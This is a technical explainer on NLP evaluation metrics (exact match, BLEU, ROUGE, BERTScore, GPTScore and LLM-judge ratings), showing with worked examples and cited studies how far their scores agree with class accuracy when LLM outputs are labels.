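# Do text-similarity scores agree with exact-match accuracy when LLM outputs are judged?

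## What do exact match, BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and GPTScore measure?

Classification means assigning an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as whether an email is spam or not, a film review is positive or negative, or a car is turning left or right. Large language models (LLMs), programs that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, now do much of this work. An older kind of classifier returns the class as a code, and testers count how often the code is correct. An LLM returns text, which testers compare with a reference, the answer they treat as correct. They can mark the text correct or incorrect and report the share of correct answers as accuracy, or they can measure how closely it resembles the reference. For the second method they usually use a metric designed for translations, summaries and other long texts, such as BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore or GPTScore.

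Research on automated driving often uses both right-or-wrong verdicts and similarity scores. *DriveLM* (2023), a dataset of questions about street scenes, has many questions whose answers are effectively class labels. The reference answer can be "Moving" for an object's status, "Go straight" for the car's goal, or "No" for whether one road user will react to another. Other references put the class in a longer sentence that also gives a reason. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), which tests models that take images and text, reports accuracy, BLEU, ROUGE-L and a rating from a GPT model. For its multiple-choice questions, it reports the accuracy and the rating together.

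### Exact match of strings and of classes

Suppose two models are shown a street scene and asked which way the car in front is turning. The reference answer is "The vehicle ahead is turning left". One model answers "The vehicle ahead is turning right", and the other answers "It will go left". A human reader would immediately see that the first answer gives the wrong class and the second gives the correct one.

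String exact match gives both of them 0, because it gives an output 1 only if the whole text equals the reference. *From Matching to Generation* (2024), a survey of search systems that write their own answers, defines a match as word-for-word identity. Testers normally clean up both texts first by converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation and stray spaces, so that "Left." equals "left". This clean-up can't turn "It will go left" into the six words of the reference.

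Class accuracy needs one more step, called label extraction, in which a rule or a second model identifies the chosen class in the output before the comparison. This example needs only a crude rule, which takes whichever word appears in the text, "left" or "right", as the class. The rule gives "left" for the reference, "right" for the first answer and "left" for the second. Class accuracy over the two answers is therefore 50%, while the string exact-match rate is 0%.

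Both procedures are called exact match, and often only a paper's method section shows which one the paper used. In *OMIBench*, a set of Olympiad science problems with several images each, Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026) tell every model to put its final answer inside a box, a typesetting command that a script can find. Exact match then compares only the contents of the box with the reference, so the reasoning before it isn't scored. Without the box, the same models would score close to zero on string exact match, even when their answers were correct. The two procedures give the same result if the model's output and the reference are both just the word "left".

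Exact match is the usual metric when the answer is a label. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic et al., 2025) compares 156 models on 23 datasets, using exact match for discrete labels and BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore for other tasks. Problems arise when a model gives the label inside a sentence, because a translation metric such as BLEU can then seem suitable.

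### Agreement on single answers and on whole models

Agreement between a similarity score and accuracy can mean two things, depending on whether the tester wants to judge single answers or compare models. Item-level agreement means that the two metrics pick out the same outputs as correct, and system-level agreement means that they rank the models in the same order.

Translation research has long distinguished scores for individual sentences from scores for whole systems. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the metric of that name, uses human grades for each translated sentence as well as a single human grade for each translation system on the whole test. A system's BERTScore is the average over all its sentences. Durmazkeser and colleagues likewise define the best model as the one with the highest average score over all queries.

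A metric can measure each model's overall accuracy perfectly and still misjudge most individual answers. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and model B gets 40. A bad metric accepts 60 of A's answers, including all 40 incorrect ones and only 20 of the correct ones. It accepts 40 of B's answers, all of them incorrect. These totals equal the true accuracies, so the metric ranks the models correctly, but it judges only 20 of each model's 100 answers correctly. The example is contrived, but it shows why a match between two leaderboards is weak evidence about any one answer.

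Item-level agreement is also harder to measure because a similarity metric gives each answer a number instead of marking it correct or incorrect. A tester can count every answer above a cut-off as correct, but the result then depends on the cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require one. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer scores above a randomly drawn incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means incorrect answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

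Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two incorrect ones score 0.8 and 0.1. The correct answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. A cut-off of 0.5 would classify three of the five answers correctly, and a cut-off of 0.15 would classify four correctly. The AUROC is 0.67 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. Stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change it either.

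### BLEU

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", stands in for human graders, who are slow and expensive. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues presented it in *Bleu*, an IBM research report dated 17 September 2001, as an automatic way to evaluate machine translation. It is based on the idea that a good translation shares many words and phrases with a professional one.

The unit of comparison is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. BLEU starts from precision: of all the n-grams in the output, what share also occurs in the reference? Plain precision is easy to fool. The output "left left left left left left" consists entirely of a word that occurs in the reference, so its precision for single words would be 6 out of 6. BLEU therefore clips the counts. Each n-gram in the reference can match at most once, and since "left" occurs there once, the clipped precision is 1 out of 6. (With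 several references, the limit for an n-gram is the highest count in any one of them.)

The usual version, BLEU-4, takes the clipped precision for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. For the two answers about the turning car, ignoring capitals, the counts are these:

| n | "The vehicle ahead is turning right" | "It will go left" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
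| 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

The incorrect answer loses exactly one n-gram at each length, the one that ends in "right".

BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. For the incorrect answer, the product is 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3, and its fourth root is 0.76. A single zero precision makes the whole mean zero, and the correct answer has three, so its mean is 0.

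The last ingredient is the brevity penalty. A system could get high precision by writing only the few words it is sure of, so BLEU multiplies the mean by a factor that shrinks when the output is shorter than the reference. With c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference,

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The incorrect answer has six words, the same as the reference, so it gets no brevity penalty and its BLEU-4 is 0.76. "It will go left" has four words, so its penalty factor is exp(1 − 6/4), about 0.61, but its score is zero regardless because its mean precision is zero. BLEU has no separate penalty for outputs that are too long, because extra words already lower the precision.

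Because BLEU can give a sensible four-word answer a score of 0, people who apply it to single sentences normally smooth it. Zhang and colleagues mention one smoothed variant, SENT-BLEU. A common smoothing method adds 1 to both the matches and the total for every n above 1, so that 0 of 3 becomes 1 of 4, 0 of 2 becomes 1 of 3, and 0 of 1 becomes 1 of 2. The correct answer then gets a BLEU-4 of 0.19, but the incorrect answer rises from 0.76 to 0.80 and still ranks higher.

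BLEU was designed to score whole test sets, not single sentences. It pools the counts and the lengths over all sentences before dividing. Pooling the two answers here gives precisions of 6/10, 4/8, 3/6 and 2/4, a brevity penalty of exp(1 − 12/10), and a BLEU-4 of 0.43, whereas the average of their separate scores is 0.38. Corpus BLEU is thus not the mean of any per-item score, and it can't be broken down afterwards to show which answers were correct.

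Tokenization also affects BLEU. If both texts end in a full stop and the software counts it as a word, the incorrect answer has one more matching single word but also one more mismatched n-gram at each greater length, and its unsmoothed BLEU-4 drops from 0.76 to 0.64. Two papers may therefore report scores that far apart only because they handle punctuation differently.

### ROUGE

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) dates from 2004 and serves the same purpose for summaries. A summary should contain the main points of the reference, so ROUGE originally emphasized recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. It uses the same clipped count as BLEU but divides it by the number of n-grams in the reference rather than in the output.

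ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The three differ in how sensitive they are to word order. Rearranging the reference into "turning left is the vehicle ahead" leaves ROUGE-1 at a perfect 1. ROUGE-2 falls to 0.60 because three of the five word pairs survive, and ROUGE-L falls to 0.50 because the longest common subsequence is "the vehicle ahead", three words out of six.

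Recall by itself has the opposite weakness to precision: it rewards an output for saying more. The answer "The vehicle ahead is turning left or right" contains every word of the reference and has a ROUGE-1 recall of 1, although it doesn't choose a class at all. Many papers therefore report an F-measure, which combines precision P and recall R. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form with a weight β:

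F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and the formula becomes F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The non-committal answer has a precision of 6/8 and so an F1 of 0.86, which is still high for an answer that names both directions. Some papers use recall instead of the F-measure. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024), for example, divides the overlap by the size of the reference alone, so a ROUGE score is ambiguous unless the variant is stated.

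For "The vehicle ahead is turning right", ROUGE precision, recall and F1 are equal because the output and the reference have the same length. Five of six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 5/6, or 0.83. Four of five word pairs match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.80. The longest common subsequence, "the vehicle ahead is turning", has five words, so ROUGE-L is also 0.83.

"It will go left" shares only the word "left" with the reference. Its ROUGE-1 precision is 1/4, its recall is 1/6, and its F1 is 0.20. ROUGE-2 is 0 because the two share no consecutive word pair. Their longest common subsequence is one word, so ROUGE-L is also 0.20.

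| Metric | "The vehicle ahead is turning right" (incorrect) | "It will go left" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| String exact match | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1, F1 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-2, F1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| BLEU-4, unsmoothed | 0.76 | 0 |
| BLEU-4, add-one smoothing | 0.80 | 0.19 |

Every overlap score in the table is far higher for the incorrect answer than for the correct one, so each score's AUROC on this pair is 0, the worst possible value. One pair doesn't show how often this happens, but nothing in either formula prevents it, because BLEU and ROUGE give the word that names the class the same weight as "the" or "is".

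### BERTScore

Zhang and colleagues built BERTScore to handle paraphrase. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same thing. BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad", which has a different meaning, because it shares two words with the reference and the paraphrase shares only one. Matching strings doesn't capture the similarity between "foreign" and "imported" because they are different strings.

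BERTScore compares contextual embeddings instead of strings. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network assigns to a token. In BERT-type networks, the vector depends on the surrounding sentence, so the "left" in "turning left" gets a different vector from the "left" in "she left early". Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. BERTScore measures the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

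The calculation then goes as follows. First the network turns every token of the reference and of the output into a vector. Then each reference token looks for its best partner in the output, the token with the highest cosine, and the average of these best cosines is the recall. The same search in the other direction, from output to reference, gives the precision. Writing xᵢ for the reference vectors, yⱼ for the output vectors, and |x| and |y| for the number of tokens in each text:

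R = (1/|x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

BERTScore matches tokens greedily, pairing each token with the most similar token in the other text regardless of the other pairings. Two tokens can therefore share a match, and BERTScore has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping.

BERTScore can't be calculated by hand from two sentences, because the cosines come from a neural network, but an example with invented values shows how it works. Suppose the reference is "turning left" and the output is "turning right", and the cosine is 0.97 between the two instances of "turning", 0.90 between "left" and "right", and 0.60 for the crossed pairs. Each token is most similar to the one in its own position, so precision, recall and F1 all equal the average of 0.97 and 0.90, which is 0.935. ROUGE-1 would give the same output 0.50, because it counts a mismatch as 0. BERTScore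 gives a mismatched word credit equal to its cosine, which is high for words used in similar ways. This helps with "foreign" and "imported", but it may not help with "left" and "right", which have opposite meanings.

The paper also describes an optional weighting by inverse document frequency (idf). Each token's weight is minus the logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so rare tokens count for more. A token that occurs in every reference gets a weight of −log 1 = 0, before a small smoothing term. If all the references in a test follow one template and differ only in the class, idf weighting would shift nearly all the weight onto the class word. When a paper says only "BERTScore", readers can't tell whether it used this weighting.

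Raw BERTScores could in principle lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but in practice they crowd into a narrow band, perhaps because of the geometry of the learned vectors. Zhang and colleagues rescale them to make them easier to read. For each language and each network they form a million pairs of random sentences from a crawl of the web, where the two sentences in a pair have next to nothing to do with each other, and take the average score of these pairs as a baseline b. A raw score s then becomes

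(s − b)/(1 − b)

Rescaling puts an output no closer to its reference than a random sentence near 0 and keeps a perfect match at 1. If b were 0.85, the toy score of 0.935 would become 0.57, and a raw 0.88 would become 0.20. Rescaling with a fixed b keeps all answers in the same order, as the authors point out, so it can't change an AUROC. But a tester who applies a cut-off of 0.8 without checking which scale the software prints could reach a different verdict.

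The score also depends on which network produces the vectors, so scores from different networks are not comparable. The authors tried twelve networks, chose the 24-layer RoBERTa-large for English, and used older translation data to pick the layer that supplies the vectors.

The paper compares BERTScore with human judgments of translations and image captions, using the outputs of 363 systems. On German-to-English translation in a 2018 competition, with 16 systems, BERTScore's F1 had a correlation of 0.999 with the human system grades, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. On Turkish-to-English, with only five systems, the correlations were 0.499 for BERTScore's F1 and 0.657 for BLEU, which mostly shows how unstable a correlation over five points is. These system-level correlations with graded quality support using BERTScore to rank translation systems, but they don't show whether it can distinguish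 one class from another in a single sentence.

### GPTScore

GPTScore rates a text by the probability a generative language model assigns to it, rather than by token-by-token comparison. Such a model can assign a probability to any text by predicting each token from the ones before it. In *GPTScore*, Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) assume that, after a suitable instruction, a model will assign a higher probability to a good text than to a bad one. The evaluator writes an instruction, adds the context and then the text under evaluation, and measures the probability of that text without having the model generate anything.

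In symbols, let h be the text, made up of tokens h₁ to hₘ. Let d be the description of the task, a the aspect of quality under evaluation (fluency, say), and S the context, which can be a source document or a reference. A template T puts d, a and S together into a prompt. Then

GPTScore(h | d, a, S) = Σₜ wₜ × log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, T(d, a, S))

where wₜ is the weight of the token at position t. Fu and colleagues treat all tokens equally. The entry on GPTScore in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* leaves the weights out of the formula, which amounts to setting each of them to 1.

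GPTScore has a maximum of 0 and no lower limit, rather than a range of 0 to 1, because it adds up logarithms of probabilities, which are never above 0. Suppose the model gives the four tokens of "It will go left" probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. Their product is 0.0036, and the natural logarithm of that is −5.63. With weights of 1/m, where m is the number of tokens, the score is −1.41. Neither figure means much except in comparison with the score of another text under the same model and prompt.

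The sum also depends on length, because each extra token adds a number that is zero or negative. Suppose the model gives the six tokens of "The vehicle ahead is turning right" probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The total is −3.50, which is higher than −5.63 despite the two extra tokens, because the longer sentence follows the expected wording until its last word. If the last word were "left", with a probability of 0.7, the total would be −2.25. The model gives the correct class a much higher probability in that position, but the correct paraphrase still scores lowest of the three, because a log-probability depends on how predictable the phrasing is as well as on what the text says.

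The choice of context matters even more when GPTScore is compared with accuracy. Fu and colleagues distinguish the probability of the output given the source from its probability given the reference, and only the second uses the reference. They use the first for dialogue turns, translation and texts written from data tables, to match how the human graders had worked. GPTScore then measures how probable the output is under the scoring model as a response to the input. If the scoring model would misclassify the input, the score will favour the wrong class. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore avoid this particular error because they always compare the output with the reference.

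The paper tests 37 datasets, 22 aspects of quality and 19 scoring models, from 80 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3. As with BERTScore, it evaluates the scores by their correlation with human judgments. For most tasks it computes a correlation for each source text across the outputs of several systems, then averages over the texts. For dialogue it pools all outputs and computes one correlation. One of the dialogue aspects is correctness, defined by a question about whether the response is correct or rests on a misunderstanding, which is the closest the paper comes to classification. Oddly, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback did worse as a scorer, in most settings, than an earlier version. This bears on how far to trust the method's underlying assumption, because it shows that a model that writes better answers does not necessarily assign better probabilities.

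### Ratings that share the name

In many papers, the "GPT score" is a number that an LLM gives when shown the reference and the output, and no log-probability is calculated. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, a survey by Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), classes GPTScore with the metrics derived from a model's probabilities and puts these ratings under prompting, where the model writes its evaluation as text. The survey also notes that companies selling access to closed models often do not release the probabilities that GPTScore needs, whereas any chatbot will supply a rating.

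Such ratings are common in driving research. *Prune2Drive* (2025), which speeds up driving models by discarding parts of their visual input, prints the prompt it uses with the DriveLM questions. The prompt asks ChatGPT to rate an answer out of 100 by its closeness to the correct answer, and to be precise to single digits, "like 62, 78, 41". It does not explain how a 62 differs from a 78. The rating has a weight of 0.4 in the overall average, twice the weight given to each of the other three components, which are accuracy on the questions with definite answers, the overlap metrics and a score for locating objects.

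*WaymoQA* (2025), another set of driving questions, has a more specific prompt, which assigns 50 points to factual correctness, 30 to completeness and 20 to clarity and relevance, and has the judge return a single integer. Taken literally, this split would let a complete and clear answer with the wrong fact collect up to 50 points. However, at least for planning questions, the instructions make the correctness of the final manoeuvre the most important factor. The prompt leaves it to the judge model to weigh these instructions against one another. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* uses GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, with rubrics that cover correctness, coherence and the fit between the explanation and the final answer. A single number covers all three, so a reader can't recover the class from it.

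The scale varies too. In *ScenePilot-4K* (2026), GPT-4o gives a "GPT-Score" between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues use "GPTScore" to mean the percentage of open-ended answers that a judge model finds equivalent in meaning to the reference, which makes it close to class accuracy. Outside driving, *Uncertainty in Language Models* uses a similar kind of score called "ChatGPT evaluation", in which GPT-3.5-turbo rates an answer's consistency with the reference from 0 to 100.

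GPTScore properly refers to the log-probability that Fu and colleagues defined. "GPT rating" is a better term for a number that a model writes when prompted, and "LLM judge" covers any model that evaluates an answer on request, whether by a rating or a verdict. An LLM judge's reliability has to be tested separately. The measure a paper used can usually be identified from the printed values. A log-probability is negative, so a "GPTScore" of 62 can't be one. A "GPTScore" of 50% beside a column of accuracies is harder to identify because it could be an average rating or the share of answers accepted, and the only way to find out is to look up the prompt.

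## Do the scores agree when the output is only a label?

Many prompts require a model to return only the class name. The output is then a label, such as "left", "not spam" or "Social Science", with no surrounding sentence to raise or lower its similarity score. Whether the similarity scores agree with exact match depends first on how many words the labels have.

### One-word labels

Take "left" as the reference. The output "left" shares its only word with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 are all 1, while "right" shares nothing and gets 0. ROUGE-L gives the same values, because the longest common subsequence is either the whole label or nothing. On one-word labels, then, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are exact match under another name. They give the same verdict on every answer, and their average over a test is the accuracy. (ROUGE-2 is useless here. A single word contains no word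 pair, so software normally returns 0 for correct and incorrect labels alike.)

Unsmoothed BLEU-4 gives 0 even to a correct label if the label has fewer than four words. The correct output "left" has a single-word precision of 1, but it contains no n-grams of two, three or four words. The software sets those three precisions to 0, which makes the whole score 0. If every label in a test is that short, every answer from every model scores 0, so the AUROC is 0.5.

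Smoothing fixes this, but the resulting score depends on the program. Adding 1 to the matches and the totals turns 0 of 0 into 1 of 1, so the correct label scores 1. Some programs record an empty count as 0 of 1 to avoid dividing by zero, and adding 1 then gives 1 of 2 for two-, three- and four-word sequences. The correct label then scores (1/8)^(1/4), or 0.59, so a model that classifies everything correctly gets a BLEU of 0.59. The wrong label scores 0 in both cases, because this kind of smoothing doesn't change its single-word precision of 0.

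Results on short answers fit this arithmetic. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) compared several metrics with human labels on answers to search-engine questions. Among the 529 answers that shared at least one word with the reference, the rank correlation with human labels was 0.46 for ROUGE-L and 0.05 for BLEU.

BERTScore gives a label a score of 1 if it is identical to the correct label, because the two texts produce the same vectors, and a score below 1 if it differs. As long as the model copies the class names exactly, a cut-off just below 1 would therefore reproduce exact match. A lower cut-off can count an incorrect label as correct if its cosine similarity to the correct one is high enough, and averaging the scores gives incorrect labels partial credit for that similarity.

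If GPTScore's prompt leaves out the reference, the score can agree with accuracy only to the extent that the scoring model itself classifies correctly. This is true for both bare labels and longer outputs.

Labels of unequal length can cause another error if the evaluator averages log-probabilities over tokens. Suppose the scoring model gives "spam" a probability of 0.55. It gives "not" 0.40 and then "spam" after "not" 0.95, so "not spam" has a probability of 0.38. "Spam" is more probable and has the higher summed log-probability, at −0.60 against −0.97. But averaging over tokens raises "not spam" to −0.48, above "spam", because its second token is almost certain once the first is there.

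### Labels of several words

ROUGE-1 can give partial credit when a label has two or more words. If the reference is "not spam" and the output is "spam", the output's one word matches, so precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67, even though the two classes are opposites. Shahi and Hummel (2026), in *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining*, mention a model that answers "Social" where the reference is "Social Science". Most readers would call that answer a near miss, but it also gets 0.67, so no cut-off on ROUGE-1 F1 can accept it and reject "spam".

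ROUGE-1 recall alone gives a wrong label a perfect score of 1 when the output contains every word of the reference, as when the reference is "spam" and the output is "not spam". A rule that accepts any output containing the reference label would also mark this output correct.

Some testers compare characters instead of words. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Edit similarity, as used below, is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer string, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Turning "spam" into "not spam" takes four insertions, and the longer string has eight characters, so the edit similarity is 1 − 4/8 = 0.50.

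| Reference | Output | Relation | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | opposite | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| not spam | spam | opposite | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| spam | not spam | opposite | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| relevant | irrelevant | opposite | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| neurology | urology | different field | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Social Science | Social | near miss | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

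Edit similarity gives the near miss a lower score than four of the five wrong classes. It suits typing errors, where one or two characters differ, but class names with opposite meanings can also differ by that little. Unsmoothed BLEU-4 would give every row 0.

Testers who can choose the class names can avoid much of this by picking names that share no words, such as "spam" and "legitimate". ROUGE-1 then agrees with exact match again.

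### Why embeddings put rival labels close together

Renaming the classes helps less with BERTScore, because words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, and opposites share most of their contexts. For example, water, weather and soup can all be hot or cold. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) quotes a linguist's definition of antonyms as words that share all their relevant properties "but one". The classes in a classification task often fit that definition. "Left" and "right" are both directions in which a car can turn, and a high cosine between them correctly reflects this, but accuracy depends entirely on the one property that differs.

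Luisto compared synonym pairs with antonym pairs in several embedding models, including BERT and a commercial one from OpenAI, and found that cosine similarities were distributed much the same way in both. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found the same in three generative models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters. In the largest, Llama 3.1, the average cosines for synonyms, antonyms and mixed pairs were nearly equal through most of the network and separated slightly at the last layer.

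They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, to name the relation between two words. On Llama 3.1, it recognized antonym pairs with up to 98% accuracy. So the vectors contain the difference between an opposite and a synonym, but the cosine hides it by summing over all dimensions. The cosine is also symmetric, so it gives the same score whether "animal" replaces "dog", which is only vague, or "dog" replaces "animal", which may be false.

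Most classification tasks have more than two classes, so opposites are only part of the problem. *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, a 2026 paper on building a dictionary of Turkish synonyms, notes that sibling classes such as "cat" and "dog" can also have cosine similarities as high as true synonyms do.

Published BERTScores for pairs of opposite bare labels are hard to find, but there are some related measurements. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studies models that embed images and texts in one space, and reports that putting "not" before a concept moves its text vector by 31% of the vector's length. If both vectors have length 1, their cosine is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. This is probably the nearest available figure for "spam" and "not spam". *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) reports a BERTScore of 0.85 for a translation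 that has "anger" where the reference has "happiness", but the other words of the sentence match and raise the score.

Correct labels that use different words don't reliably score higher than this. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) found an average cosine of 0.76 in BERT's last layer for single-word pairs that human raters had given the top mark for equivalence. "Garbage" and "trash" reached 0.96, but "fervor" and "enthusiasm" only 0.52. Abbreviations can score even lower. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus report a BERTScore of 0.43 for "the NFL" against "National Football League".

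These figures come from different embedding models, so comparing a 0.95 from one with a 0.52 from another doesn't prove that a wrong label scores higher than a right one. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared scores within each of nine models, using whole sentences. The reference "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.97 with its negation and 0.82 to 0.95 with a paraphrase. The negation scored higher in eight models and tied in the ninth.

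That example is worse than average. Across all sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77% of the time. Embeddings do register a "not", but too weakly for the score to be reliable on a single verdict.

### Partial credit in a taxonomy

Partial credit for a wrong label is sometimes reasonable. Calling a Norway spruce a conifer is vague but true, while calling it a mushroom is false. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, tested whether similarity scores reflect such differences, which would give them information that exact match lacks.

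The test needs a measure of how wrong a label is. A taxonomy is a tree of classes that runs from one general root down to the most specific classes, such as species. Let A(v) be the set that contains the class v and every class above it up to the root. For one answer,

hierarchical precision hP = |A(output) ∩ A(reference)| / |A(output)|

hierarchical recall hR = |A(output) ∩ A(reference)| / |A(reference)|

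and the values for a whole test are the averages over all answers. Precision falls when the output leaves the correct path, and recall falls when it covers only part of that path. In one of the paper's examples the reference is "train" and the output is "a mode of transport". Everything above the output also lies above "train", so hP is 1, but a quarter of the path to "train" is missing, so hR is 0.75. A model that takes Stirling Castle for the Château de Ranrouët gets 0.83 on both measures, because the two castles share most of their path. Neither measure is a substitute for accuracy, which would be 0 for the castle.

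Snæbjarnarson and colleagues drew 100,000 pairs of labels from two taxonomies. One covers the 10,000 species in iNaturalist21, a collection of nature photographs. The other was built from the knowledge base Wikidata and covers the subjects in the image benchmark OVEN, including food, sports, cars and landmarks. Each pair had a reference, which was always one of the most specific classes, and a candidate up to seven steps away in the tree, with all distances equally common. For hierarchical recall, they allowed only candidates above the reference, so every candidate was true and hierarchical precision (hP) was always 1.

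They then correlated each similarity score with hP or hR using Kendall's τ, which is based on how often both measures put any two label pairs in the same order. It's 1 for complete agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed order.

| Score | iNaturalist21, hP | iNaturalist21, hR | OVEN, hP | OVEN, hR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Output contains the label | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
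| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Sentence-BERT cosine | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| CLIP, text with text | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| CLIP, image with text | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

(Sentence-BERT produces one vector for a whole text, and CLIP embeds images and texts in the same space.)

The hR columns show whether a score drops as a true answer gets vaguer, from "gray seal" to "seal" to "animal". On species, ROUGE reaches 0.41 and BERTScore 0.31. ROUGE presumably does moderately well because species names often contain the name of the group. The hP columns show whether a score drops as the candidate gets further from the correct branch. BERTScore's 0.01 on species means it has almost no relation to that distance. A bird from the same family and an unrelated plant are about equally likely to get the higher BERTScore.

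BERTScore's pattern reverses on the OVEN labels, with correlations of 0.27 for hP and 0.18 for hR, so its failure on species isn't a fixed property of the metric. The network may have learned more about everyday names than about rare species names. Every correlation in the table is statistically significant, even 0.01, but with 100,000 pairs, significance is very weak evidence that the scores agree to any useful degree.

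These label pairs are synthetic, though, and no model produced them. Real mistakes aren't spread evenly over seven distances, since a model is more likely to confuse two sparrows than a sparrow and a fern. The correlations also concern how wrong a label is rather than whether it is wrong. Exact match has a correlation close to 0 because it gives nearly all these pairs the same score.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also matched 416 real model outputs to the species taxonomy by hand, then used each score to pick the most similar label from thousands. BERTScore picked the right label for 11.3% of the outputs, fewer than exact match (17.5%) or ROUGE (30.0%). A procedure that first looks for label names in the text and uses CLIP for the remaining cases got 47.1% right.

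In the second, they scored eight vision-language models on 6,000 images from each collection. Exact match on species ranged from 0.4% to 14.4%, and ROUGE stayed within two points of it for every model. BERTScore ranged from 45.5 to 54.6, so a model that almost never named the species still scored nearly half the maximum. But BERTScore ranked 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as exact match, and 27 of 28 on OVEN. A score can therefore rank whole models sensibly even when its values are far from their accuracy.

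### Research fields under three matching rules

Shahi and Hummel gave four open models the titles and abstracts of 24,911 scientific papers and asked for the research field at three levels, with 4 domains, 14 subjects and 40 topics. They got the best results by asking in steps, first for the domain, then for a subject from a list for that domain, then for a topic from a list for that subject. They counted an answer as correct under three rules: exact match, edit similarity above 0.7, and cosine similarity above 0.7 between sentence embeddings from a BERT-type network.

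At the domain level the rule made no difference. Llama 3.1 got 90.1% under all three, and no other model's figure moved by more than 0.1 points. The domains have clearly different names, and the models evidently copied them. Further down, the rules diverge:

| Model | Level | Exact match | Edit similarity > 0.7 | Cosine > 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Subject | 78.5% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
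| Llama 3.1 | Topic | 46.8% | 47.0% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 | Subject | 74.1% | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 2 | Topic | 37.2% | 37.4% | 40.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | Subject | 74.5% | 74.9% | 77.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | Topic | 25.0% | 26.1% | 36.9% |
| Phi 3.5 | Subject | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.6% |
| Phi 3.5 | Topic | 23.2% | 23.4% | 23.9% |

The paper's headline accuracies, 80.5% for subjects and about 50% for topics, use the cosine rule. Llama's topic accuracy is 3.7 points higher under that rule than under exact match, a difference of about 920 papers. Mistral Nemo's is 11.9 points higher, so nearly a third of the topics that the cosine rule accepts aren't exact matches. Mistral Nemo trails Gemma by 12.2 points under exact match and by 3.1 under the cosine rule.

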